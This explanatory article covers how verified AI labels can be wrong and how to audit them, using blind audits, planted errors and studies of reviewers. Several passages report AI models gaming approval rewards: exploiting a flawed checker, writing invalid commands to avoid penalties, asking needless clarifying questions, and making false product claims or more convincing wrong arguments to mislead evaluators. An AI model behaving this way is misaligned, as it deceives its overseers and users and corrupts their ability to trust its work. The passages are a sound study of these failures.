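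Feng and colleagues also tested the idea on a real training task, in which a model calculated eigenvalues (a set of numbers that characterise a matrix). The first model was accurate to within 1% on about a fifth of problems. The researchers then trained new models from scratch on its answers. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers did worse than the first model. Training on only the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy. When the filter also let through a random share of the wrong answers, the new model still beat the first as long as that share was no more than roughly half.

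A reviewer can be good at a task without being good at filtering others' work. In a second test, Feng and colleagues had Llama-2, a Meta language model, write news summaries, then compared ways of selecting some of them for training. Llama-3, its successor, wrote better summaries, but training on the ones it selected worked no better than training on a random selection, while training on Llama-2's own selection worked better.

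Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that the 2024 theory treats a model's errors as random noise in the labels. They studied a reviewer who has a slightly wrong belief and accepts whatever is close enough to it. Their mathematics covers models that predict a number. In an invented example, 60% of a phone bill is a business expense, but the clerk thinks it is about 70% and accepts any suggestion between 55% and 85%. The model's suggestions are initially scattered around 40%. She approves only the higher ones, so retraining raises the average. The model is most accurate when the average gets close to 60%, which happens soon. But the range she approves is still centred on 70%, so further retraining moves the average past 60% to about 70%.

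Yi and colleagues proved in general that the model converges to the reviewer's belief, or "knowledge center". The squared distance between the two shrinks by at least a fixed factor each round, apart from random noise that fades as the number of approved examples grows. A stricter reviewer makes the model converge faster, but to the same belief. If that belief is right, the model keeps improving. If it is slightly wrong, the model improves at first and then stalls or gets worse. If it is badly wrong, retraining makes the model worse.

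Their experiments fit this fairly well. An image generator started with only 500 real handwritten digits, then trained for 40 rounds on whichever of its own images another model judged best. With a good judge, its images improved quickly and then levelled off at an error score of 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits (lower is better). With weaker judges, progress stopped early or reversed. A news-summary model also levelled off, but a mistaken judge can't explain that, because the program picked the best summaries by comparing them with human-written ones.

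Unlike these experiments, an accounting office keeps receiving new invoices, and its clerks type in the code they think is right when they reject a suggestion. These differences make collapse unlikely, but they don't remove the limit. A clerk who mistakenly believes that design tools belong under "marketing" will approve that code when it is suggested and type it in when it isn't.

### When approval is the reward

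Supervised training on approved suggestions teaches the model to repeat mistakes that reviewers have already let through. Reinforcement learning can also teach it new ones, because the model tries different answers and is rewarded for whatever gets approved.

Cursor's example reward for its autocomplete, explained earlier, gives 0.75 points for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection. Suppose a training program applied it to the clerk's verdicts:

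| Suggested code | Chance that the clerk accepts it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 0.70 |
| Wrong and easy to see | 20% | −0.05 |
| Wrong and hard to see | 95% | 0.70 |

Replacing an obvious mistake with a correct code raises the reward by 0.75, but so does replacing it with a mistake the clerk won't notice. What the model learns therefore depends on which replacement is easier for it to produce.

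What the model learns also depends on whether the reviewer's mistakes are predictable. Gupta and Joshi planted a flaw in an automatic checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", the model learned to use the word and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. When a flaw of this kind worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. By analogy, a model could learn to exploit a reviewer who reliably trusts any answer with a convincing citation, as many of the physicians described earlier did, but not one who misses errors at random when she is tired.

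The best-known experiment with human evaluators used models that are now old. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a reward model to predict people's judgements and then trains the main model to score well on it. In two versions of the experiment, the model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes and access to the story. In the third, the model wrote short programs, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to test each one. The reward in this version stood in for human judgement. A program earned it by passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that the students mostly wrote a few simple tests.

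| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last two columns are 1 − d, so on programming, for example, the students' detection rate fell from about 70% to 52%. Unlike in the retraining example, a change in the mix of questions can't explain the fall, because Wen and colleagues counted only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The students didn't put in less effort either, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

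When the trained model answered wrongly about the stories, it invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less than before training. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed all the tests that a student wrote.

Later work casts doubt on how far these numbers apply to normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models in the story task had never seen the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding good. The main model saw only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short. Training can teach a model little except how to sound right when the model can't find the right answer.

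Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two story versions with a newer model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they cut the text but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern didn't return. The missing text therefore explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not explain everything else that went wrong in 2024. They didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators. They still think the general risk is real, especially when companies train on feedback from users.

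In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that cutting long texts is common in practice, and that they withheld the story from the task's own reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. Their 2024 paper didn't explain this, and I wouldn't use its numbers to predict what happens in a well-run training project. But the disputed conditions are ordinary in approval work. When the invoices for a business purchase and a director's personal purchase are identical, a reward for approval can teach the model only which account code the clerk will find plausible. The model has little room to be persuasive if it suggests only a code, and much more if it also writes an explanation.

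### Do users expose a model that games its reward?

Cursor has described two cases from its coding agent, Composer, which people use daily to write and edit code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how they retrain it on users' responses as often as every five hours.

The first case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. The training system discarded any example in which Composer had written an invalid command. Composer learned to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because these never received a negative reward. Invalid commands could become more likely even without earning a reward, because each failed attempt with valid commands made such attempts less likely, and the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

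In the second case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. A risky edit could lose points but a clarifying question couldn't, so Composer began asking questions instead of editing. Some questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't limit them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that training on live users gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to get something done and are "less forgiving", so each attempt to exploit the reward becomes a kind of bug report.

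That argument is convincing for failures that users can see. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets a broken command or a third clarifying question will be annoyed straight away. But Cursor says it caught the problem with clarifying questions through its own monitoring, not through complaints. The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, and both problems arose because it didn't.

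Users can also reward the behaviour they are supposed to expose. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart-shaped "Love" reactions from users. In a live test, the version trained most strongly for this received 28% more hearts than the ordinary version, but scored lower on helpfulness and safety. Too much of this training led the model to end its responses with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts as they leave a conversation, so these farewells could earn them easily without deceiving anyone or giving anyone a reason to complain.

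Feedback can push a model in the opposite direction from Composer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), about training chatbots on user signals, reports that people tend not to give a thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, but give one later when they get a concrete answer. A reward model trained on those signals learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. The developers decided such models were unsuitable as a direct reward and used them only to help rank candidate responses.

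The argument is weakest when users can't see the error. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied an imaginary online shop in which an AI assistant has information about the products but the customer sees only the prices. The customer therefore couldn't recognize and report a false claim at the time of the sale. They compared a language model before and after training for immediate customer satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature that the customer wanted, it claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% after. When its information showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's own probability estimates suggested that it hadn't become much more confused about the facts, but its statements no longer followed those estimates. The shop was designed to create a conflict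 between honesty and satisfaction, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about other products.

Judging suggestions later helps catch some hidden errors. Cursor compares versions of Composer partly by whether edits stay in the user's code, a measure that rose by 2.28% in a live test. This is better than counting acceptances, because a programmer who finds a bug the next day will probably remove the edit. But an edit with a bug that nobody finds still counts as a success. In accounting, errors can take much longer to discover. If a tax inspector is the first to notice that the design tools were under the wrong account, a model that retrains daily may have trained on that mistake hundreds of times.

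## How can one measure whether verified labels are accurate?

To find out how accurate its verified labels are, an organisation has to compare some of them with answers that the AI's suggestions didn't influence, which takes expert time. How often reviewers accept suggestions or agree with each other doesn't measure accuracy, though organisations may be tempted to rely on these figures because they already have them.

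### Why can't the acceptance rate settle it?

Suppose two offices each review 1,000 suggested codes, and nobody in either office ever rejects a correct one (f = 0).

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy (p) | 90% | 95% |
| Detection rate (d) | 50% | 100% |
| Correct codes confirmed | 900 | 950 |
| Wrong codes confirmed | 50 | 0 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong codes among those confirmed | 5.3% | 0% |

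Both databases contain 950 confirmations and 50 rejections. With a million more clicks, we could measure the 95% acceptance rate more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which office has the errors. When f is 0, the acceptance rate is 1 − (1 − p)d, so a rate of 95% tells us only that (1 − p)d is 0.05. If the model were right half the time (p = 0.5) and clerks caught one error in ten (d = 0.1), the acceptance rate would also be 95%, but 47% of the verified labels would be wrong.

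Tracking the rate over time or breaking it down by invoice type doesn't help, because each period and each type has its own unknown p, d and f.

Comparing clerks is slightly more useful. If two clerks receive random invoices from the same queue and one accepts 97% of suggestions while the other accepts 90%, the difference must come from the clerks' judgment, not the model. But their clicks don't show whether the stricter clerk is catching more errors or rejecting more correct codes.

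### Does agreement between reviewers help?

An office could have two clerks review the same suggestions and see how often they agree. The usual measure is *Cohen's kappa*, which adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two clerks like the one in the retraining example, who caught most of the 60 easy errors but almost none of the 40 hard ones, would agree on about 89% of the suggestions. Each would reject 9.5% of them, so they would agree on 83% by chance, which makes kappa about 0.37.

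Kappa measures consistency, so it can be high even when reviewers are wrong. These two clerks would both confirm 36 of the 40 hard errors, and each would count as agreement. If they approved every suggestion without reading it, their final codes would match on all 1,000 invoices and kappa for the codes would be 1.

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how much AI suggestions inflate agreement on a subjective task. Online workers read 200 quotes from New York community discussions about Covid-19 and chose which of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 3.1.

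Without suggestions, the majority labels included 40% of the themes that GPT-4 proposed. With suggestions, they included 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. When the screen highlighted the suggested themes in advance, the share that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%. The suggestions also changed the mix of labels. Annotators who worked without them found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19.

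Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that match the human labels with the share of the human labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its labels were the same both times. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

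Some of this rise may be real improvement. The unaided annotators weren't experts and often disagreed, and a suggestion can remind someone of a theme that applies. But we can't tell from the 0.79 how much is improvement, because the model's suggestions influenced the answers it was scored against. A second AI model isn't a fully independent check either, since GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more (0.62) than either did with unaided annotators.

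Suggestions seem to have had a milder effect on video labels. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, asked 18 volunteers to divide surveillance-style videos into events and label each event. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five that a model had already labelled. Agreement between pairs of volunteers was 0.62 on the videos labelled from scratch and 0.67 on the pre-labelled ones, on a scale that, like kappa, adjusts for chance. Volunteers also agreed more closely on when events began and ended in the pre-labelled videos.

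Pre-filling the labels barely changed their variety. Gutiérrez and colleagues measured variety with *entropy*, which is higher when annotators spread their answers more evenly over more labels. For the type of event, entropy was 1.17 with pre-filled labels and 1.18 without. For whether the event was normal or abnormal, it was 0.60 with pre-filled labels and 0.64 without. Annotators relabelled half of the model's segments and left only 24% unchanged, so they were not just accepting its suggestions without review.

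This study is small and didn't test whether the assisted labels would make a model look better. Entropy can also stay the same when the labels change, for example if annotators split evenly between "fight" and "robbery" without suggestions and evenly between "fight" and "game" with them.

A more direct test is to ask the same question with and without the suggestion. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, did this while relabelling four well-known image collections. At least 11 people judged each object after seeing a proposed class, and for a small set of objects the team also collected answers without a proposal. In one collection of everyday photographs, and for kitchen objects in another, people chose the proposed class more often when they saw it. The effect was weak or absent in one collection of street scenes. An organisation therefore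 has to measure how much suggestions influence reviewers on its own cases.

### When everyone judges the same proposal

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all answer the same leading question. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. Its creators searched the web for each class name, showed the results to several annotators, and asked which photographs contained that class. They kept the photographs that a convincing majority confirmed. The annotators didn't know the other classes.

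ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. An annotator shown a small terrier labeled "Scotch terrier" may reasonably accept the label, and so may every other annotator, even if the dog is a different breed.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, tested what happens when people have to choose between labels. They collected about 14 possible labels for each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, mostly from the guesses of ten image classifiers. One group of annotators judged each label separately, as in the original project. Another group saw the labels that the first group had favored and picked one for each object.

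When annotators judged labels separately, they often confirmed several that couldn't all be true of the same object. In those cases, the search that had found the photograph determined its ImageNet label, and the annotators only approved it. More than a fifth of the photographs contained objects from two or more classes. In nearly a third of these, most annotators thought the main object was not the one in the ImageNet label.

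Image classifiers still predicted the ImageNet label for those photographs far more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned quirks of the dataset that people don't notice. For example, a soldier's uniform may be more prominent than his spiked helmet, but a classifier can learn that ImageNet labels such pictures by the helmet.

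Similarly, an invoice clerk may confirm "marketing" for a design tool because it sounds reasonable, although she would also have confirmed "software" if the model had suggested it. If several clerks did the same, a majority vote would turn the model's guess into a verified label.

### Can statistics work out who is right?

The *Dawid-Skene method*, published in 1979, estimates reviewers' accuracy from their answers alone. It starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority vote, and calculates how often each reviewer disagrees with that guess. It then recalculates the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

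This works well if reviewers make mistakes independently, meaning that among items with the same right answer, one reviewer's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Showing reviewers the same suggestion breaks this assumption. If one clerk misses a wrong suggested code, the code is probably plausible, so her colleagues will probably miss it too.

Suppose three clerks like the one in the retraining example review every suggestion. Because they reject hard errors exactly as often as correct codes, the method would treat the hard errors as correct and, given enough invoices, produce these estimates:

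| | Dawid-Skene estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy (p) | 94% | 90% |
| Detection rate (d) | 80% | 50% |
| Wrong codes among those one clerk confirms | 1.3% | 5.5% |

Using ten clerks would produce the same wrong estimates with more confidence. The method needs outside information, such as cases whose correct answers someone has established separately.

### How does a blind audit work?

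In a *blind audit*, a second expert answers the case without seeing the AI's suggestion or the first reviewer's verdict. A firm could run one on its invoice codes as follows:

1. Draw invoices at random from both the confirmed and the rejected suggestions, after the clerks have finished with them. If the system applies some codes without asking anyone, sample those too.
2. Give each invoice to an experienced accountant, with the supporting documents but no code. Hide the codes on the supplier's earlier invoices as well, unless somebody has checked them independently, because they may be the model's own past suggestions.
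3. Compare the accountant's answer with the suggestion and the stored code. Where they differ, ask a third expert to decide, showing the candidate answers in random order without saying where each came from.
4. Calculate the error rate for each type of invoice, then combine the rates according to how common each type is.

Suppose a firm audits 500 of the 10,000 suggestions its clerks reviewed. The rejected suggestions matter because they show which errors the clerks caught and which correct suggestions they rejected by mistake.

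| First verdict | Suggestions | Audited | Wrong in the audit | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 9,050 | 400 | 22 (5.5%) | 498 |
| Rejected | 950 | 100 | 53 (53%) | 504 |

About 1,000 of the 10,000 suggestions were wrong, so p is about 90%. The clerks caught 504 of them, so d is about 50%. They also rejected about 446 of the 9,000 correct suggestions, which makes f about 5%. The audit has recovered all three numbers that the clicks couldn't reveal. (Planted errors are another way to measure d.)

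The third expert is needed because auditors make mistakes too. If the accountant gets 4% of the invoices wrong, she will disagree with about 15 of the 378 correct codes in the confirmed sample. Counting every disagreement as a labelling error would raise the error rate from 5.5% to about 9%. It is also worth asking the third expert to check some invoices on which the accountant and the clerk agreed, because those two may share a mistaken belief about the rules.

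Auditing existing labels doesn't reveal missing ones. To measure how many were missing, Penquitt and colleagues had experts search whole images for unlabeled objects. Depending on the collection, between 11% and 42% of the visible objects had no label in the original annotations, although the highest figure includes areas that the original project had deliberately ignored. The equivalent for exam proctoring is to have a second proctor watch randomly chosen stretches of video, including those the software didn't flag.

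### Random samples and targeted ones

To find as many errors as possible, it makes sense to look where they are likely. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, by Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), illustrates this approach and its limits. The paper examines MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether AI can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. To produce the benchmark's reference answers, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts and a program calculated the scores from them.

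Ye and colleagues ran a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, five times on each of the 1,047 test questions, without showing it the original answer. They generally kept a new answer only if at least four runs agreed. By this measure, at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or impossible to work out from the notes. Three physicians then divided up 50 questions on which the old and new answers differed sharply, and worked out the scores without seeing either answer. They agreed with 37 of the new answers and 10 of the original ones.

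The team chose 50 questions on which the two sets of answers disagreed, so the 10 out of 50 doesn't mean that only 20% of all the original answers are right. The 27% comes from five runs of the same model, which can repeat the same misreading, and the physicians disagreed with 13 of the model's 50 answers. To estimate an error rate from the physicians' work, the team would also have needed them to answer a random sample of questions. An office with limited time could check some random cases to estimate the error rate and some suspicious ones to find errors to fix.

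The errors affected both measurement and training. Four newer models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the corrected answers than against the original ones. Most of the corrected answers came from Gemini, so some of the gain may reflect mistakes that AI models share. The training result doesn't have this weakness, because it was measured on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model in the same way, one on the original answers and one on the corrected ones. The first scored 38.4% on the physicians' questions, and the second scored 51.9%.

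### How many labels are enough?

Finding 22 errors in 400 randomly chosen labels gives an estimated error rate of 5.5%. The usual 95% margin of error for a share e in a sample of n is

1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n).

For an observed rate of 5.5% in a sample of 400, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.055 × 0.945 / 400), or about 2.2 percentage points, so the true rate is plausibly between 3.3% and 7.7%. The Wilson interval, which Penquitt and colleagues used, is more reliable for small shares and gives 3.7% to 8.2%.

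Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, so 1,600 labels would give about 1.1 points either way. The uncertainty also affects d. In the audit above, clerks would catch about 63% of wrong suggestions if the error rate among the confirmed labels were 3.3%, but about 42% if it were 7.7%. This range does not yet allow for chance in the sample of rejected suggestions.

Finding no errors in a sample of labels only sets an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is e, the chance of drawing 300 correct labels in a row is (1 − e)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when e is about 1%, so an auditor who finds no errors in 300 labels can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of labels checked, so 30 labels without an error are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

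Small groups need their own samples. If only 20 of the 400 audited invoices come from new suppliers and 6 of those have the wrong code, the estimated error rate for new suppliers is 30%, give or take 20 points. Auditing 200 invoices from new suppliers and 200 from the rest would narrow that margin. If new suppliers account for 5% of all invoices, their error rate should then count for 5% of the combined estimate, even though they make up half the sample.

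The formulas also assume that errors in different labels are independent. A model tends to repeat a mistake on every invoice from the same supplier, so 400 invoices from 10 suppliers are much weaker evidence than 400 invoices from 400 suppliers. An audit measures only the labels from the period it sampled, so last year's error rate may no longer apply if the model retrains every day.

### Answers that experts had already checked

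Data that experts have written and reviewed can still contain many errors. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that specialists wrote to test AI models. People wrote the answers, so mistakes in them are evidence about expert review in general, not about automation bias. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) write in *Humanity's Last Exam* that reviewers didn't have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

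The research organisation FutureHouse later used both people and AI to check the answers to the biology and chemistry questions against published literature. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

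The way the organisers chose questions probably made the problem worse. They accepted only questions that leading AI models failed, and a question with a wrong reference answer almost always passes that filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 3% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong reference answers and that models fail 10% of the sound ones. The filter keeps the 30 faulty questions and 97 sound ones, so 24% of the final set is faulty. Reviewers would have to catch most of those errors to get back to the original 3%.

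The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam paid people to report serious errors, in a programme that ended in March 2025, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Community Feedback Expansion*. Such rewards help find errors but can't give an error rate, because volunteers choose which questions to examine. Phan and colleagues also report audits of 200 questions, in which experts disputed 15.4% of the answers. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The organisers also set up HLE-Rolling, a version they continue to update.

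For biology, chemistry and health, the disputed share was about 18%, or 25% if one expert's dissent was enough. Because the counting rule can change the result this much, an office that audits its labels should decide how to settle disagreements before it sees the results. Otherwise, it may be tempted to choose the rule that gives the better figure.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They had outside specialists judge each question, answer and explanation separately, and compared the reference answers with repeated attempts by several AI models. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for faulty items, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. *HLE-Verified* kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

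Not all of the other 1,832 questions had wrong answers. Some were revised only to fix a faulty explanation or a formatting problem, and the uncertain ones needed expertise or evidence that the team lacked. Even so, the errors lowered test scores. Models typically scored 7 to 10 points higher on the revised exam as a whole, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had changed.

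The specialists saw the existing answer when they judged it, so they may have approved some wrong answers that a blind audit would have caught. The evidence also included the AI models' attempts, which could have favoured corrections that the models agreed with. Zhai and colleagues limited this risk by leaving the final decision to experts.

### Waiting to see what happens

Later events sometimes show whether a label was right better than any reviewer could have at the time. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious growth was cancer. A supplier may return a payment that went to the wrong account, and a programmer may delete suggested code because it doesn't work. These outcomes are useful because they don't depend on a second opinion about the same evidence.

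Outcomes are often known for only some cases. Doctors biopsy growths that look suspicious, so biopsies reveal false alarms much more readily than missed cancers. If a radiologist wrongly approves the label "harmless", the patient may not get a biopsy, and doctors will find the error only if the patient falls ill later. An evaluation therefore also has to follow up patients whose scans looked normal.

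An outcome may also test the wrong thing. A returned payment can reveal wrong bank details but not a wrong ledger code, because the supplier doesn't care which account the customer records the payment under. Code that survives may still contain an undiscovered bug. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (Sserunjogi, Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) studied 265 proposed software changes for which developers had consulted ChatGPT. It treats the adoption of ChatGPT's code as a record of developers' decisions, not as a measure of the code's quality. A project may also reject a change for reasons unrelated to quality, such as somebody else having already done the work.

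A blind audit can show how many errors do not show up in later outcomes. Suppose the firm's accountants, without knowing about the audit, had corrected only 2 of its 22 wrong codes by the end of the year. Later corrections would then reveal about one error in eleven, and a firm that relied on them would estimate its error rate at 0.5% instead of 5.5%. One in eleven is a rough estimate because it is based on only 22 errors, but it is enough to show that a lack of complaints is weak evidence of accuracy.

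### What if there is no reference answer?

For some judgement calls, no audit can say whether the label is right, but several other checks are still possible.

A program can catch some wrong labels without knowing the right answer. It can check that an account code exists, that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, or that an analysis produces the same result when rerun. A label that passes these checks may still be wrong.

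An organisation can also measure how much the suggestions influence its reviewers. It could withhold the suggestion in a random share of cases and compare the answers, as Penquitt and colleagues did. When two options are both defensible, it could instead randomise which one the AI recommends, as in Anthropic's trial with data analysts. If reviewers mostly follow the recommendation, their approvals are poor evidence that the AI chose well.

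Unaided experts can provide a standard of comparison even when they disagree. If two accountants working alone choose the same account for 70% of difficult invoices, a model that matches one of them 70% of the time agrees with her about as often as her colleague does. If accountants who saw the model's suggestions matched it much more often, that would suggest the suggestions had influenced them. Where the disagreement reflects real ambiguity, it may be better to store the spread of answers than to force a single label. Penquitt and colleagues, for example, record the share of annotators who chose each class.

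Reviewers also need a way to record that the evidence doesn't settle the question. In MedCalc-Bench, Ye and colleagues replaced 66 of the original scores with "not available" because the patient notes didn't support a calculation. A proctor who can only uphold or dismiss a flag must guess when the camera didn't capture what the candidate was looking at, and the database records that guess as a ruling.

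## Can planted errors and click records show who is really checking?

An organisation can test whether its reviewers catch errors by mixing *planted errors*, which are suggestions it knows are wrong, in with ordinary suggestions. If a clerk catches k of n planted errors, her estimated detection rate is d = k/n. This test would quickly distinguish the two offices that both accepted 95% of suggestions, because out of 100 planted errors, clerks in Office A would catch about 50 and clerks in Office B would catch all 100.

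The estimate of a clerk's catch rate is rough when she has been tested on few planted errors. If she catches 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 70%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40% to 60%. An office with ten clerks can pool their results and get a usable figure for the whole team long before it has one for any single clerk.

Together with the acceptance rate A and the false rejection rate f, the detection rate also reveals the model's accuracy:

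p = (A + d − 1) / (d − f).

The firm can estimate f by mixing in suggestions that it knows are correct. For the original invoice clerk, p is (0.905 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.5 − 0.05), or 0.9. This estimate is accurate only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the model's own. If she catches 60% of the planted errors but only 50% of the model's, the firm will conclude that 3.6% of her confirmed codes are wrong, when the true figure is 5.5%.

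### Fake cheating alerts

Duolingo tried this on the proctors of its online English exam, whose results can affect university admissions and visas. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, tested how proctors handle alerts for copy-typing, which means typing out text from another source instead of composing an answer. Duolingo's software uses the rhythm of a candidate's keystrokes to flag possible copy-typing, and it flags about 1% of candidates who aren't copying. A proctor then watches the recording and upholds or rejects the alert.

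The team attached fake alerts to 170 past sessions in which neither the software nor the proctors had found anything wrong, then added these sessions to the proctors' normal queue without telling them. The candidates in these sessions already had their certified scores, so a wrong verdict couldn't hurt anyone.

Proctors upheld half of the fake alerts. Yet they consistently score above 90% on routine accuracy checks, according to *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, a talk by Ortmann Lee (2026), one of the researchers. These figures can both be true, because if nine alerts in ten are correct, a proctor who upholds every alert is right 90% of the time.

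Duolingo then changed its guidelines. It had originally told proctors to look for irregular typing, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. The new guidelines dropped irregular typing, which the software had already judged, and added the presence of an external resource. Duolingo also told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw nothing suspicious in the video. About four months later, the team repeated the test with 170 different sessions.

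| Share of alerts that proctors rejected | Original guidelines | Revised guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fake alerts, all candidates | 50% | 71% |
| Fake alerts, American, Canadian and French candidates | 68% | 87% |
| Fake alerts, Chinese candidates | 18% | 71% |
| Fake alerts, Indian candidates | 40% | 58% |
| Genuine alerts | 9% | 13% |

The differences by nationality are troubling, even though each group had only 15 to 30 candidates. Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld about four in five fake alerts against Chinese candidates. A model trained on such rulings could learn to flag Chinese candidates more often, and this bias would not be visible in the overall figure of 50%.

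The fake alerts may also have been easier to reject than the software's own mistakes, because they were added to sessions where the software had classed the typing as normal. The software's own false alarms come from candidates whose typing resembles copying.

### Did the new guidelines help?

Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are false and proctors treat them like the planted fake ones. Proctors would wrongly uphold 5 of them under the original guidelines and 2.9 under the revised ones. If they reject 9% of the 90 correct alerts under the original guidelines and 13% under the revised ones, they would miss 8.1 and 11.7 cheats respectively. For every 100 alerts, the change would spare 2.1 honest candidates and let 3.6 more cheats through, so it is worth making if a wrongful accusation does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a missed cheat.

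That calculation is probably too pessimistic. A "genuine" alert here is one the software actually produced, and some of those alerts must have been false. If the 9% and 13% apply to all 100 alerts, then 5 of the 9 rejections were right under the original guidelines and 7.1 of the 13 under the revised ones. Missed cheats rise only from 4 to 5.9, slightly less than the fall in wrongful accusations. If 18% of the alerts were false, almost all the rejections in both periods could have been correct, and proctors would then have missed hardly any cheats.

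Even on the pessimistic reading, the proctors seem to have become better at telling good alerts from bad ones, as well as more willing to reject alerts. Their sensitivity, calculated the same way as the clerks', rose from 1.34 to 1.68. But Belzak and colleagues didn't randomly assign proctors to the two sets of guidelines, and they acknowledge that the two tests used different sessions several months apart, so something other than the guidelines may have contributed to the change.

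### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports have much more experience with planted errors. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-rays of some passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these fakes, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many fakes a screener has to see before her score is reliable. They defined *reliability* as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, enough for a first impression, required between 93 and 189 fakes per screener, depending on the half-year. A reliability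 of 0.8, the minimum they recommend if a score has consequences for the screener, required between 159 and 324.

The required number rose because the screeners' scores rose. Once most screeners catch nearly everything, luck accounts for more of the remaining differences between them. Scores may have risen because the screeners became more skilled, or because they learned to recognise the images, since the airport was replacing only about a tenth of the set each year.

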